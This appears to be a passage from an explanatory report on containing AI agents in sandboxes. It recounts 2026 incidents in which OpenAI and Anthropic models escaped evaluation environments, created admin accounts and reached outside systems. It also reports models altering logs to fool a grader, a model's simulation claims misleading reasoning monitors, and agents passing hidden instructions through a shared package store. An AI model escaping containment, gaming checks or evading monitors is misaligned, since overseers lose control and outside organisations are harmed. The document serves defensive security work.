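Acceptance tests check for known mistakes, so an important sandbox also needs people or models to look for new ones. Capable models can do some of this work, since they found the container weaknesses planted in SandboxEscapeBench. The fragile command blocklists on GitHub suggest that there are many mistakes to find.

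Products in ordinary use have failed under attack too. Pwn2Own is a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating unknown flaws in popular products. In 2026, its Berlin event introduced a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. Rashidi describes the conditions for a valid entry:

- The attack had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page, a repository or a media file.
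- It had to exploit a flaw in the agent during a common coding task.
- Getting the model to produce forbidden text did not count unless the attack crossed a security boundary.
- Attacks that needed an unsafe mode, or one without permission checks, did not count either.

Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three products. One entry earned $40,000 for a single mistake in how Codex handled input, and two separate entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that someone had already reported to the vendor. Across all categories, the event paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws.

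The contest can't show which agent is safest, because the number of entries depends on prizes and on what contestants chose to study. But its rules are a good standard for a company's own tests. They exclude failures that a user causes by turning protection off, and count only those that an outsider could cause while the user is doing normal work.

Stronger boundaries need the same scrutiny. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which tried GPT 5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking. The firm blamed the amount of exposed software, which even a display increases. This supports using a virtual machine with few devices, like Firecracker's, but doesn't show that Firecracker would contain such an agent.

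Research hasn't yet shown whether a buyer's money is better spent on isolation or on finer permissions, because there is no shared benchmark for either. Rashidi reviewed five isolation papers and six permission papers, and none compared its design with the other kind. The researchers mostly chose their own attacks, and none retested their defences with the bypasses that had defeated real blocklists. Rashidi suggests using those bypasses as a common test. Until someone does, a company can at least run the same acceptance tests on every product it is considering.

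### What delay cost OpenAI

Testing a sandbox before use can miss flaws, so someone also has to watch it while it runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which warnings didn't lead to action. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment and gained access to outside systems, including parts of Hugging Face's. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the models used previously unknown flaws.

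OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The timeline combines its public statement with the technical report that OpenAI released alongside it:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet | The leaders of the later response did not grasp the significance of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
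| 4–5 July | A shared internal service failed, and staff found signs of an intruder with administrator rights | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the evaluations, found the connection and told Hugging Face |

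Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the alert of 27 June. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Stopping the evaluations after the alert, and keeping them stopped until somebody understood the activity, would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, but concedes that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

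OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, but did not use them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system knowing what the agents had done. Not using the monitors is still hard to excuse, because these tests involved capable models deliberately run without the usual safeguards.

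In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI then blocked the evaluation from running and required all such research work to run in a microVM, initially with no outgoing connections. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the affected family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. An organisation can't reliably shut down a model unless it knows everywhere the model is running.

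### Anthropic's open connection

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 runs found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises in environments built by an outside partner. They were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

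The review began on 23 July and found all three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of the monitoring Anthropic had then, because it generally reviewed only a sample of such runs afterwards. The three incidents involved 6 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of them. Checking for an open connection before the exercises started would have been far more effective than looking for the consequences.

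In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its review had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to read the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. It found no other cases of similar severity.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. But those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. A record of network connections doesn't depend on what the model writes, so a host should check the model's reasoning against that record.

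Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the repairs. A classifier now watches for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks its outside testers to follow a set of practices:

1. Verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and keep keys outside it.
2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, without internet access and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
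3. Confirm that the task has a solution, since an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around its limits.
4. State what the agent may and may not do as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the connection is open by mistake, whereas "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
5. Monitor the run continuously, and stop it if the agent goes beyond its scope.

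When Anthropic checked its own recent evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the sandbox.

### Logging, alerts, patching and shutdown

Few companies run hacking exercises, but anyone who lets an agent run code has the same duties on a smaller scale.

A useful log records the code that ran, the tool calls and all attempted connections, including those the firewall blocked. The host should store the log where the sandboxed code can't write to it. OpenAI found that some of its models had tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to deceive an automated grader, but the models did not change the logs that OpenAI's monitors read.

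An alert needs to go to someone with the authority to stop the work. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also aims to send the notification within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a concern, so an agent might continue for an hour. That is much better than three weeks, but an agent can take many steps in an hour. OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

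A smaller company can often do this already. The finance manager's script is allowed to contact only one destination, so a request to any other is suspicious. The host can end the session at the first refused connection and send the log to an administrator. If it was a false alarm, the manager loses a minute and runs the comparison again. Automatic shutdown is harder to justify for a task that has been running for days or controls something people depend on, so these tasks need a safe state to stop in and a person on call.

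Shutdown has to revoke the agent's keys as well as stop its code, because a copied key still works after the session ends. The administrator should be able to revoke the keys, and should practise doing so.

Keeping a sandbox patched is just as important. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding its damaged service in early July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's technical report confirms that agents exploited a publicly known kernel flaw on 19 July. Patching wouldn't have stopped the agents from using flaws that were still unknown, but it would have removed an easy next step.

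Published guidance supports much the same measures. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists excessive agency and unbounded resource consumption among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. After the OpenAI incident, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, passed on recommendations to enforce strong authentication, permit only approved addresses, minimise outgoing connections and treat outside code as untrusted (*OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*).

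The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes a problem that a network test can miss. An agent had permission to call a booking service, but no rule limited whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a person, an operation, a resource and a condition, and letting permissions shrink but never grow when one agent passes work to another. An acceptance test should therefore include an attempt at a forbidden operation on a permitted service.

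### Is sandboxing enough?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asked this question in the title of his September 2026 post. The case for sandboxing is that ordinary security failures explain much of what went wrong. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, says the OpenAI incident is more about containment than about an attacker, and argues that long-established fundamentals still decide the outcome. This fits the evidence well, since OpenAI's agents shared a login, a known kernel flaw went unfixed, and staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

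But a sandbox protects only against what it blocks, and a useful agent needs some channels to stay open. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Green points out that OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes and still left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages. Those instructions changed what other agents did. Green argues that if email, chat and shared documents take the place of that store, personal agents have the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads from one system to the next. The worm could spread even if each sandbox worked as designed, because the user wants the agent to read and send messages.

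In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training evidently helps, but 30% is still far too high to leave the sandbox open.

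How much protection a sandbox provides depends on what the agent has to do. A growth comparison that uses only local files can run without a network connection, so a well-tested sandbox provides most of the protection it needs. If the assistant also reads and replies to incoming mail, the sandbox can't distinguish proper messages from harmful ones, so safety depends on permissions, rules about where data came from, and the model's behaviour.

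In October, 420 scientists called for better-behaved models and stronger containment in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They want organisations to keep models with hacking skills disconnected from the internet by default, at least at first. This is reasonable for a test environment but would make most office assistants useless. They also want an international body to record containment failures and eventually publish them. There is already some evidence that disclosure works. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and the two affected organisations it first reached had not known that anything was wrong.
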